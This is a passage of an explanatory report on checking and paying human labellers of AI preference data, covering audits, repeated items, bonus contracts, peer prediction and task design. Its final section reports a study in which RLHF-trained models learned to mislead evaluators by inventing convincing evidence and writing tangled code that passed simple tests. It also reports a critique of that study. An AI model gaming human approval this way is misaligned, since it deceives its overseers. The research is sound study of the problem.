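For one item, c is the chance that a careful labeller picks A minus the chance that they pick B, multiplied by the same difference for the expert. The overall c is the average across all items. If a careful labeller picks A 80% of the time and the expert picks it 75% of the time, c for that item is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Values that low are realistic. Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on about 63% of their sample, which implies an overall c of 0.26 if the workers were careful throughout.

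The formula also shows why kappa is a poor measure of effort. When A and B are equally common, the kappa between labeller and expert is c × h. A kappa of 0.3 could come from a labeller who is careful on every item when the items are unclear (c = 0.3, h = 1), or from one who guesses half the time when the items are clearer (c = 0.6, h = 0.5).

Suppose the developer wants to tell a labeller who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of items, with a 5% risk of error each way. With c = 0.3, the careful labeller matches the expert 65% of the time and the other does so 62% of the time. If p₁ and p₀ are these two rates, the number of items needed is roughly:

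$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}+\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\right)}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

By the normal approximation, in which 1.645 standard deviations leave 5% in one tail, the audit would need about 2,800 items. Liu, Wang and colleagues take 1,000 labels a week as an example of one person's output, so the audit would use up nearly three weeks of it. They remark that a developer with that much expert time available could have the experts do the labelling.

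They also calculated a best case for four real datasets, in which the auditor knows what share of people prefer each response. On three of them, the auditor still needed 100 to 500 items to reach a reasonably reliable verdict on one labeller. The fourth required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

### Asking the same person twice

A self-consistency check shows a labeller the same item twice and compares the two answers. In the model, a guesser repeats the first answer half the time. A careful labeller changes their answer with probability d/2, so d measures how inconsistent careful people are. The chance of getting the same answer twice is then:

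$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h(1-d)}{2}$$

With d = 0.1, the labeller who is always careful repeats 95% of answers, and the one who guesses on a fifth of items repeats 86%. The gap is nine points instead of three, and results also vary less when the rates are near 100%. The same formula for n gives about 107 items. The developer could pass anyone who repeats at least 98 of them.

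The saving in money can be even larger. If a label costs $2 and an expert's judgement costs $20, the repeated items cost $214 and the audit costs $56,000. Repetition also compares labellers only with themselves, so differences of taste don't count as carelessness.

However, the result depends heavily on d. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times only 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If all ten were careful, d would be about 0.64, and the check would need about 1,870 items instead of 107. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, some of the people may have been careless, and the scale included an "about the same" option.

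An audit may not do better on such items. If the expert is no more consistent than the labeller, c can't be larger than 1 − d, because on average two people can't match each other more reliably than they match themselves. In that case, repetition needs no more items than an audit. An audit can be more informative only if the expert is more consistent than the labeller and largely shares their preferences.

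People are more consistent on some other tasks. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who sorted the same news texts by topic twice scored about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. A developer should therefore measure d on its own items, using labellers it already trusts, before setting a pass mark.

The formula also assumes that a labeller is careful either both times they see an item or neither time. If lapses happen at random instead, the chance of being careful both times is h², which replaces h in the formula. The labeller who guesses on a fifth of items would then repeat only about 79% of answers, and about 40 items would be enough.

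Labellers who remember their first answer can repeat it without thinking, so the second showing has to come much later. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* used a substantial delay and reversed the order of the responses. Without the reversal, labellers who always click on the left would get a perfect score, but with it they contradict themselves every time.

Repeating an item in a different format is riskier than repeating it unchanged, because a developer might mistake the effect of the format for carelessness. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people score responses one at a time and also compare them in pairs. People's scores implied the same preference as their comparisons only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people agreed.

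### Labellers who are consistently wrong

The model treats every careless answer as a coin toss, but many careless people follow a rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pick it again next week, whichever side it is on. Suppose the longer response is the more popular one in 60% of pairs, and the expert picks the more popular one 75% of the time regardless of length. With c = 0.3 and d = 0.1 as before, three labellers would get these results:

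| Labeller | Matches the expert | Repeats own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on every item | 65% | 95% |
| Guesses on a fifth of items | 62% | 86% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 55% | 100% |

The worst labeller comes first in the repetition check and last in the audit. With the same 5% risks, the audit needs about 260 items to tell them from the careful labeller. Test questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better would be even quicker, since this labeller gets every one wrong, but the developer has to suspect the labeller's rule before writing them.

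A perfect consistency score can be a warning sign. A labeller with a 95% chance of repeating each answer would repeat all 107 less than once in 200 attempts. Some careful people are more consistent than others, so a perfect score justifies an audit but not dismissal.

Copying from a chatbot also produces consistent answers. In the news-topic study, GPT-4o scored 0.93 for consistency when it labelled the texts twice, compared with the person's 0.80. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports 0.99 for a Llama model that labelled 1,000 texts twice. A labeller who pasted every item into a chatbot might therefore look more careful than an honest colleague. A consistency check also misses anyone who gives consistently wrong labels, whether from ignorance, a misread instruction or a wish to change the model.

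### The checks that dataset builders report

Combining checks is not technically difficult. DialCrowd 2.0, a free toolkit by Huynh and colleagues, supports repeated items and test questions, calculates each worker's agreement with the others (kappa), and flags unusual speed or unvarying answer patterns. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that repeated items and test questions both mean paying for duplicate work.

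It is much harder to find out which checks people actually use. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) compared recommended practice with what dataset builders described in their papers. It found that reporting was poor overall. Builders often did not properly explain how they had planned and carried out the labelling, who had done it, or which quality checks they had used.

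Missing details also make quality checks hard to count. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of human labelling in language research from 2018 to 2025, records a paper as having no quality filter if the paper gives no details of one, or if the researchers hired experts and trusted their judgements. Its count therefore can't distinguish dataset builders who checked nothing from those who checked but didn't report it.

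## Paying for careful work

A check changes how people work only if something they want depends on the result. For most labellers that is money, although someone who labels to change the model may not care about a bonus.

Crowd platforms usually pay a fixed sum per finished item. If an item pays $2, a worker who spends six minutes judging it carefully earns $20 an hour, while one who skims it in two minutes earns $60. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that hourly pay could discourage rushing, but that vendors who pay by the hour may still set quotas. Hourly pay also gives workers no reason to think hard. Shah and Zhou (2014) add in *Double or Nothing* that workers paid per item also answer questions they are unsure of, which raises the error rate.

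### A bonus for passing a check

The developer can instead pay a bonus to labellers who pass a check. Under the earlier model of careful and guessed items, a labeller who is careful on every item repeats 95% of answers, and one who is careful on 80% of items repeats 86%. Suppose the developer repeats 25 items and pays the bonus to anyone who gives the same answer on at least 23. If q is the chance of repeating one answer, the chance of passing is:

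$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=23}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{25-k}$$

The chance of a bonus is then about 87% for the fully careful labeller and 30% for the other, so full care raises it by 57 percentage points. If the labeller values the extra time and effort at $20, full care is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $20/0.57, or about $35.

The pass mark matters a great deal:

| Pass mark out of 25 | Careful on every item | Careful on 80% of items | Smallest bonus that makes full care worthwhile |
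|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | passes 99.9% of the time | passes 87% | $159 |
| 23 | passes 87% | passes 30% | $35 |
| 25 | passes 28% | passes 2% | $79 |

With a mark of 20, nearly everyone passes, so extra care hardly improves a labeller's chance of passing. With a mark of 25, the developer would spend less on average, about $22 per careful labeller instead of $31, because 72% of careful labellers would get nothing. Few would stay long on those terms.

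The $35 bonus also makes full care pay better than only one of the alternatives. Someone who guesses throughout would pass about once in 100,000 attempts, but if guessing saves $100 of effort, the bonus has to reach about $115 before full care pays better. In practice, the risk of losing the job provides some of this incentive. The bonus doesn't deter a labeller who always picks the longer response, because that person repeats every answer and so always collects the bonus.

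### What imperfect checks cost the developer

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much a developer loses because it can check only n items. Their benchmark is an ideal case in which it observes the labeller's care directly. Let V* be the developer's net benefit in that case (the value of the labels minus the pay), and let Vₙ be the best it can achieve with n checked items. For a pass-or-fail bonus, the loss is:

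$$V^* - V_n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\right)$$

For pay that rises in a straight line with measured quality, it is:

$$V^* - V_n = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{I\,n}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means the loss shrinks at this rate, apart from a constant factor. Going from 100 checked items to 10,000 cuts the loss about 100-fold with linear pay but only about 14-fold with a bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n.

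The quantity I measures how much one checked item reveals about care:

$$I = \frac{m^2}{1-m^2h^2}$$

Here h is the share of items on which the developer would ideally want care, and m is the strength of the check, which is the earlier c for an audit and 1 − d for repeated items. With h = 0.9 and the earlier values of m, 0.3 for an audit and 0.9 for repeated items, a repeated item gives about 24 times as much information as an audited one. With linear pay, an audit would therefore need about 24 times as many items to reduce the loss to the same level.

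### Why labellers drift towards the pass mark

The rate for bonuses is slow because a labeller who is almost sure to pass has less reason to be careful. If the labeller's behaviour stayed fixed, more checking would make a wrong verdict exponentially rarer.

Suppose a labeller would be careful on 80% of items without any bonus, and each further percentage point of care costs them $1. The developer repeats 1,000 items, sets the mark at 900 and pays $35 for reaching it. A labeller who took care on every item would fail less than one time in a million, so the last few points of care add almost nothing to the chance of earning the bonus. The labeller's best choice is to take care on about 93% of items, with a 2% risk of failure. With 10,000 repeated items, the best choice falls to about 90.5%, close to the 89% that corresponds to the mark, and the risk of failure is still about 0.6%.

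In the proof, the gain from a little more care follows a bell-shaped curve centred near the pass mark. More checks make the curve taller and narrower. The labeller settles on the side of the curve above the pass mark, at the point where the gain from a little more care equals the burden of the extra effort. The distance between this point and the pass mark shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), and the chance of failing shrinks as 1/√(n log n). Liu, Cai and colleagues extended the result from simple counts of matching answers to a wide class of quality measures, including scores on test questions.

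Failures cost the developer money because labellers dislike uncertain income. They want higher average pay in return, and that premium grows roughly with the variance of their pay. Under linear pay, the variance falls as 1/n.

In the running example, the linear contract would pay about $2.22 for each percentage point of self-agreement, or $8.89 for each of the 25 repeated items that matched. The standard deviation in a careful labeller's pay from chance would then be about $10, compared with $12 under the $35 bonus. With 1,000 repeated items, the standard deviations would be about $2 and $5. A developer that repeats only 25 items therefore has little reason to prefer either contract for its convergence rate.

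Another drawback of linear pay is that someone who guesses throughout still matches about half the time and would collect about $111. The developer can subtract this amount from the base pay only if the base pay is large enough. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over how much care labellers take.

Several assumptions carry these results:

- Labellers are averse to risk. If they cared only about average pay, and the developer could set payments freely, a linear contract would reach the ideal with a single checked item.
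- Labellers can vary their care freely. Frick and colleagues had shown in 2023 that when people choose among a few fixed levels of effort, the loss from a bonus shrinks exponentially. A labeller who could choose only 80% or 100% care would have no way to settle just above the mark.
- Each further step of care costs at least as much as the last, and payments stay within fixed limits.
- The developer knows enough about labellers' costs and attitudes to predict how they will respond. This is perhaps the least realistic assumption, since the cost of care varies from person to person.

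The rates are theorems, which Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate with calculations on preference datasets. Neither paper observed labellers drifting towards a pass mark.

### Paying labellers by one another's answers

A developer without test questions or expert time can pay each labeller according to how their answers relate to other people's. This is called peer prediction, a field that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser started in 2005.

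Labellers who are paid only for agreeing with each other can earn more by hiding what they know. For example, a labeller who notices something dangerous in a response, but thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will miss it, earns more by marking the response safe.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser propose paying a labeller according to how well her label predicts a colleague's. Software turns her label into a forecast of the colleague's label and pays $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. Suppose the developer knows that when one careful labeller marks a response unsafe, a second does so 40% of the time, and that after a "safe" label the figure is 5%. A labeller who thinks a response is unsafe therefore believes there is a 40% chance that her colleague will mark it unsafe. If she labels it unsafe, the software forecasts 40% and she expects 76 cents. If she labels it safe, the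 software forecasts 5% and she expects 64 cents. Honest labelling is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no labeller gains by abandoning it while the others stay honest.

However, the developer has to know those percentages in advance. Labellers can also earn more without reading the items. If they all mark everything safe, each earns nearly $1 per item in this example, while honest labellers average about 94 cents. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids the need for advance knowledge by also asking people to predict how others will answer. But it needs many people to judge each item, an objection Dasgupta and Ghosh raise in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013).

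Dasgupta and Ghosh's own method uses the fact that labellers judge many items. It pays two people for agreeing on a shared item, then subtracts the agreement one would expect from their habits elsewhere:

$$\text{payment} = A - \big[f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\big]$$

A is 1 if the two labellers agree on the shared item and 0 if they don't. f₁ and f₂ are the shares of other items that each labeller marked "safe", and the two sets of other items don't overlap. If one labeller marked 8 of 10 other items safe and the other marked 7 of 10, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Each labeller then earns 0.38 units if they agree on the shared item and loses 0.62 if they disagree. The developer can add a fixed sum so that nobody's pay goes below zero.

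If everyone always answers "safe", agreement and expected agreement are both 1, so the payment is 0. Random answers also earn 0 on average. The average payment is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, so only agreement beyond chance earns money. If both labellers are right 90% of the time and 80% of responses are safe, they average about 0.205 units. If care costs 30 cents per label, a unit has to be worth about $1.50. When 98% of responses are safe, the average falls to 0.025 and the unit has to be worth about $12. This makes the method very expensive for rare harms, which safety ratings are often meant to catch.

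Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays labellers more. Their proof covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and labellers who are right more than half the time when they try.

Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to more than two answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Their Correlated Agreement rule counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance. No strategy pays more than honesty, and answers that ignore the item pay less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the rule needs only two people and two items, but the developer must know which answers tend to occur together. The rule may also fail to distinguish similar answers. Suppose labellers rate harm as none, mild or severe, and the last two occur together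 more often than chance. The rule then counts mild and severe as a match, so a labeller who calls every mild harm severe earns as much as an honest one.

Other papers aim for stronger guarantees. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) proposes a rule under which honesty is a best choice whatever other people do. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which honesty improves the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. This matters if the developer pays a bonus only for scores above a threshold, because honesty can raise a labeller's average score and still make them less likely to reach the threshold.

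### Whether labellers can agree on something cheap

Critics of peer prediction argue that labellers can coordinate on answers that take no effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh have a good reply for the case where labellers give every item the same answer, since their method pays nothing for this. They also show that careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance, however small, that each item has a trusted labeller who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The developer doesn't need to know who the trusted labellers are. Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that labellers don't know whose answers the software will compare with theirs, so they can't make a private deal.

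These replies fail if labellers coordinate on an easily spotted feature of the item itself. If everyone picks the longer response, their answers vary from item to item and still match perfectly. When the software shuffles which response appears on each side, expected agreement is 50%, so each person earns 0.5 units per item. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, which would have earned them only about 0.21 units per item. Labellers wouldn't need to conspire, since length is easy to notice. Pasting items into the same popular chatbot would work nearly as well.

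A few trusted labellers would not fix this. In the earlier example, a careful labeller matched the expert 65% of the time, and one who followed length did so 55% of the time. On the same assumptions, a careful labeller matches one who follows length 56% of the time. If everyone else follows length, a labeller who switches to careful work gains only if the developer compares them with the expert on more than 80% of items. This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's theorem, which assumes that answers given without effort are unrelated to the item.

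Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown made this objection in a 2016 paper subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*. They argued that a developer with some trusted judgements should simply pay labellers for agreeing with those. They seem to be right about preference labels, since labellers can easily agree with each other by going on length, tone or formatting. Peer prediction also penalises careful people with unusual tastes, so it suits questions of fact better than questions of preference.

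Labellers can also collude by passing work to one another. In *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (2020), Li, Wang and colleagues set workloads and extra pay so that workers gain nothing by overstating their quality or secretly hiring weaker workers. They found that paying weak workers enough to admit they are weak can tempt good workers to claim the same. They treat each worker's quality as fixed, so the rule doesn't address effort, and they test it only in simulations.

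### Paying people to skip

A labeller who isn't sure can do less harm by leaving an item blank, but flat pay per item discourages that. Shah and Zhou offer a "not sure" option and pay according to the hidden test questions. They start from a fixed amount and multiply it once for each test question:

- by 0 if the answer is wrong
- by 1 if the labeller skipped the question
- by 1/T if the answer is right, where T is the confidence above which the developer wants an answer.

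With T = 0.8, three test questions and a maximum bonus of $10, the starting amount is $10 × 0.8³, or $5.12, and each right answer multiplies it by 1.25. Three right answers earn $10, two right and one skipped earn $8, and any wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero. If a labeller is 60% sure of an answer, giving it multiplies the expected bonus by 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, while skipping leaves it unchanged, so skipping is better. At 90% confidence, the factor for answering is 1.125, so answering is better.

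Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only payment rule that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted test question wrong. They report that in preliminary experiments on Mechanical Turk, with over 900 worker-task pairs, data quality often at least doubled for the same money or less.

In the example, though, someone who skips every question still gets $5.12. Using ten test questions would reduce that to $1.07, but this could be harsh. A labeller who answered all ten, with a 95% chance of being right on each, would lose the whole bonus 40% of the time. Shah and Zhou also restrict the method to questions with one correct answer. With preference labels, people would skip whenever they doubted that the developer shared their view, so the developer would lose honest disagreement as well as guesses.

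### Whether bonuses improve the work

Ho, Suri and colleagues ran the most informative experiments, reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They offered Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents for a task and randomly chose who could also earn a $1 bonus for good work.

| Task | Workers | Effect of the bonus | Did people who spent longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling errors in an article | 1,000 | 1.3 more errors found | Yes, 0.42 more errors per minute |
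| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 800 invited | More correct answers than under any other pay scheme | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No clear effect overall | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear effect | No |

The bonus helped where extra effort produced better work. On the handwriting task, workers without a bonus were already 95.2% accurate, so there was little room to improve. On the speech task they were only 75.4% accurate, but a bonus could not help workers transcribe words they could not make out.

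For the spelling task, giving everyone the extra dollar worked as well as making it conditional, but cost $1.50 per person instead of 97 cents. Ho and colleagues think flat pay already works partly like a bonus, because workers fear the buyer will reject poor work. When the researchers promised payment to anyone who found at least one error, people without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors.

The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact pass mark. A five-cent bonus made little or no difference, while workers found about 1.4 more errors for each additional dollar. Pass marks of 25% and 75% of the errors that other workers found gave similar gains, though the result for 25% was statistically weaker, and a pass mark of 100% gave no clear gain. Workers who had to find "at least 5" errors found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others found, even though 25% also came to about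 five. This fits the idea that people aim for the pass mark when they know it, but the first group didn't stop reading any earlier, so something else may explain the difference.

These results help reconcile earlier studies, which Ho and colleagues review. Shaw and colleagues compared 14 incentive schemes and found little effect, but their bonus was only 3 cents on a base of 30. Of their four performance-based schemes, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a statistically significant difference, which modestly supports tying pay to agreement with other workers. Gneezy and Rustichini found that students did worse on IQ questions with a very small bonus than with none, so a token bonus may be worse than leaving pay alone.

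In their face-labelling experiment, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that neither bonuses nor extra pay for photographs with more faces improved the boxes people drew.

None of these experiments tested whether a bonus improves alignment labels. Liu, Cai and colleagues came closest with their experiment on test questions, which paid participants £1 plus a possible 50 pence bonus. But they offered the bonus to everyone, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it.

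The other experiments suggest that bonuses would help with tasks where labellers find more mistakes by trying harder, such as checking facts or reading a long answer to the end. They would probably help less with matters of taste. Ho and colleagues recommend running a cheap pilot in which a small group earns a flat rate, to see whether the people who take longer do better work.

A full trial would randomly offer some labellers a bonus and compare the groups on a measure that the bonus doesn't reward. In the earlier example, a bonus that raised careful work from 80% to 100% of items would raise agreement with an expert only from 62% to 65%. Detecting that difference would take about 5,600 audited labels per group. At $20 each, the audits would cost about $220,000, a little under half the price of the smaller labelling contract that Lambert describes.

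## How the labelling task causes or prevents mistakes

A bonus can persuade labellers to read both responses in full, but careful, honest labellers can still choose the worse one because of how the developer set up the task. Labellers on a project usually see the same kind of screen, so the mistakes it causes are often systematic.

Even the layout of a task can change the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, describes an experiment in which people labelled tweets under five designs of the same task. Depending on the design, they labelled between 52% and 59% of the tweets as offensive, and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. The accuracy of models trained on the labels varied by two or three percentage points.

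### Comparing, scoring and declining to choose

Developers mostly ask labellers to compare two responses, because people use rating scales differently. A strict labeller might score two responses 3 and 2 where a generous one scores them 5 and 4, though both prefer the first. If each labeller scored only one response, the better response could get a 3 from the strict labeller and the worse one a 4 from the generous labeller. However, scores can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison can't.

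Comparing responses doesn't seem to produce much more agreement than scoring them. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the 1-to-5 scores from their relabelling study into preferences, two people agreed 54% of the time (kappa 0.38), versus 59% (kappa 0.40) for direct comparisons. The format did affect which items people disagreed about. Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements under one format also had them under the other, so disagreement about an item doesn't prove that it is ambiguous.

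A developer can also show two responses side by side and ask the labeller to score each one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, chose this arrangement because earlier research had found that people agreed most when they scored several outputs shown together.

Dsouza and Kovatchev let people say they had no preference, and people did so in 20% of comparisons. Two people chose opposite responses only 19% of the time. In another 22% of cases, one person had a preference and the other had none. This milder disagreement made up more than half of the total, and forcing everyone to choose would have turned about half of it into opposite choices.

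A labeller may decline to choose between two responses because they are equally good or because the labeller can't tell which is better. If they are equally good, forcing a choice does little harm, since guesses split evenly and an even split correctly gives a reward gap near zero. But if the responses recommend different doses of a drug and the labeller doesn't know which is safe, an even split is wrong, and labellers who pick the more confident answer may do worse than guessing. A developer that offers separate "equally good" and "cannot tell" buttons can send items marked "cannot tell" to an expert, such as a pharmacist for the drug question. Some labellers will click "cannot tell" to avoid hard work, so the developer has to watch how often each person uses it.

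### Confidence ratings

The developer can also ask labellers how sure they are and give more weight to confident answers. If their mistakes are independent and each labeller is right with a known probability q, the best weight for a vote between two options is:

$$w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One labeller who is 90% sure therefore outvotes five who are 60% sure and all disagree with her. If her confidence is justified, the weighted answer is right 90% of the time, whereas a majority vote of the other five is right only 68% of the time. If she is actually right only 60% of the time, so is the weighted answer, and the developer would have done better to ignore her confidence.

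The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists whether such weights would improve alignment as an open question in its research agenda. AISI suggests giving less weight to particular answers, or to particular people whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. A developer could identify those people with hidden test questions. In the study of memory described earlier, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, so the strength of a preference is some guide to whether a person would repeat it, though not to whether it is correct.

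### Order and session length

Labellers judge a response partly against what they have just seen. After a very rude response, a mildly rude one may seem polite, or the labeller may carry the harsh judgement over to it. Labellers who see the items in the same order will tend to make the same mistakes. Eckman and colleagues therefore recommend a different random order for each labeller, so that the mistakes that still occur don't all skew the labels in the same direction.

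Shuffling which response appears first has the same benefit. Dsouza and Kovatchev's participants chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. They also tended to score the first response higher when they saw it alone, so the first responses were probably better, and the order doesn't seem to have affected the choices.

Ranking several responses at once may cause another problem. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer. For instance, labellers might come to prefer a long answer over a short one after also seeing a clumsier long answer. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, their paper, notes that researchers have rarely applied such findings to judgements of open-ended text.

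Judgements can also drift during a session. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that people became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more items. They may have become tired or used to the material. AISI warns that people looking for rare failures find it difficult to sustain attention because nearly everything they see is fine, and it wants research on remedies. Mixing in known failures might help by giving reviewers something to find.

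### Time per item

Giving labellers more time per item means buying fewer labels for the same money. The earlier formula for random errors gives a rough way to weigh the two. If a share e of labels are flipped, the information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2e)². Suppose labellers flip 20% of labels when they have six minutes per item. With three minutes, the developer gets twice as many labels, so the faster pace is better only if:

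$$2(1-2e)^2 > (1-2\times 0.2)^2$$

This holds if the error rate is below about 29%. But the comparison doesn't apply to systematic errors, such as missing a false citation because finding it takes longer than the time allowed.

AISI lists the effect of extra time as an open question. It adds that the best strategy is to decide quickly on very easy items and on very hard ones, where more thought is presumably unlikely to help.

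Records of how long people took don't help much in setting a time limit. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no relationship between time spent and accuracy among 2,784 people checking figures in company reports. But people may take longer when they find a task hard, which could hide any benefit from the extra time.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

An overall score lets labellers decide how much each fault matters, and they may not give factual errors the weight the developer wants. Hosking and colleagues tested this with 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of Prolific workers scored each text's overall quality, and another group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than false statements or misrepresentations of the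 source material did.

Asking about accuracy separately gives the developer a label for it, but labellers' answers to separate questions still influence one another. The researchers included some texts that a model had written in response to a different request. These texts were off topic but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told people to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. People still rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since people rated the off-topic text below the other text on the screen in over 97% of cases. More likely, they formed a low opinion of the whole text and let it affect their other answers.

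Assigning each question to a different person may not solve this, because each of them still reads the whole response. For factual accuracy, the developer could extract each claim and have a labeller check it without seeing the surrounding prose. That would remove the influence of tone, but the labeller could no longer tell whether a true statement was misleading in context.

### Discussion before voting

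Discussion is most useful when one labeller notices something the others missed. Suppose a response contains an invented court case, and each of five labellers has a 20% chance of noticing. Without discussion, the chance that at least three notice, so that the majority rejects the response, is only about 6%. Discussion could raise the group's success rate to as much as 67%, the chance that at least one labeller notices, if that person can show the others that the case doesn't exist.

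Discussion can also spread a mistake if the most persuasive person is wrong. The five votes are no longer independent afterwards, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks.

AISI cites research in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy, and asks whether it would also improve alignment labels. A developer that tries this should record a private vote before the discussion and a second vote after it. On items with known answers, it could check whether people who changed their minds usually moved towards the right answer. Discussing every item would be expensive, so it makes most sense to discuss the items where the first votes differ. Discussing only those items would miss an invented case that nobody noticed, but discussion couldn't have helped with that.

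### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether tone affects how people judge facts. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions were to use complex or simple language. Crowd workers then judged 1,500 responses. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error.

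The crowd workers missed some factual errors overall, but they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer that trained on the workers' judgements would have penalised the more accurate style. Complex language hardly changed the workers' estimates of factual errors.

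The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgements are an imperfect standard. But this alone seems unlikely to explain the contrast between assertive and cautious responses.

Responses that people found more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large number of human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Training on human preferences may have caused this by rewarding an assertive tone, but Llama 2 also differs from the other models in many other ways.

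AISI notes that people can use features such as tone and confidence to judge whether a human expert is trustworthy, even when they know little about the subject, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Human experts risk their reputations when they are confidently wrong, so they have a reason to sound sure only when they are. But if labellers reward confidence whether or not it is justified, training a model on their approval encourages it to sound sure even when it is wrong.

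### Wrong answers that became harder to detect

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

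The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed two very simple tests, because people in a pilot had relied on simple tests of their own.

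| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

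Approval rose substantially, but the answers hardly became more correct. In the first version of the reading task, people ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so neither group had become lazier.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so people had to rely on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed all of those tests but only 27% of the full set. On the reading task, people also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, so weighting their labels by confidence would have given those mistakes extra influence.

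Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The model being trained usually saw only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way could still learn to sound convincing, even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

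Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but used a newer model and gave both that model and the reward model the full passage. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the software had also shortened about 30% of the programming problems.

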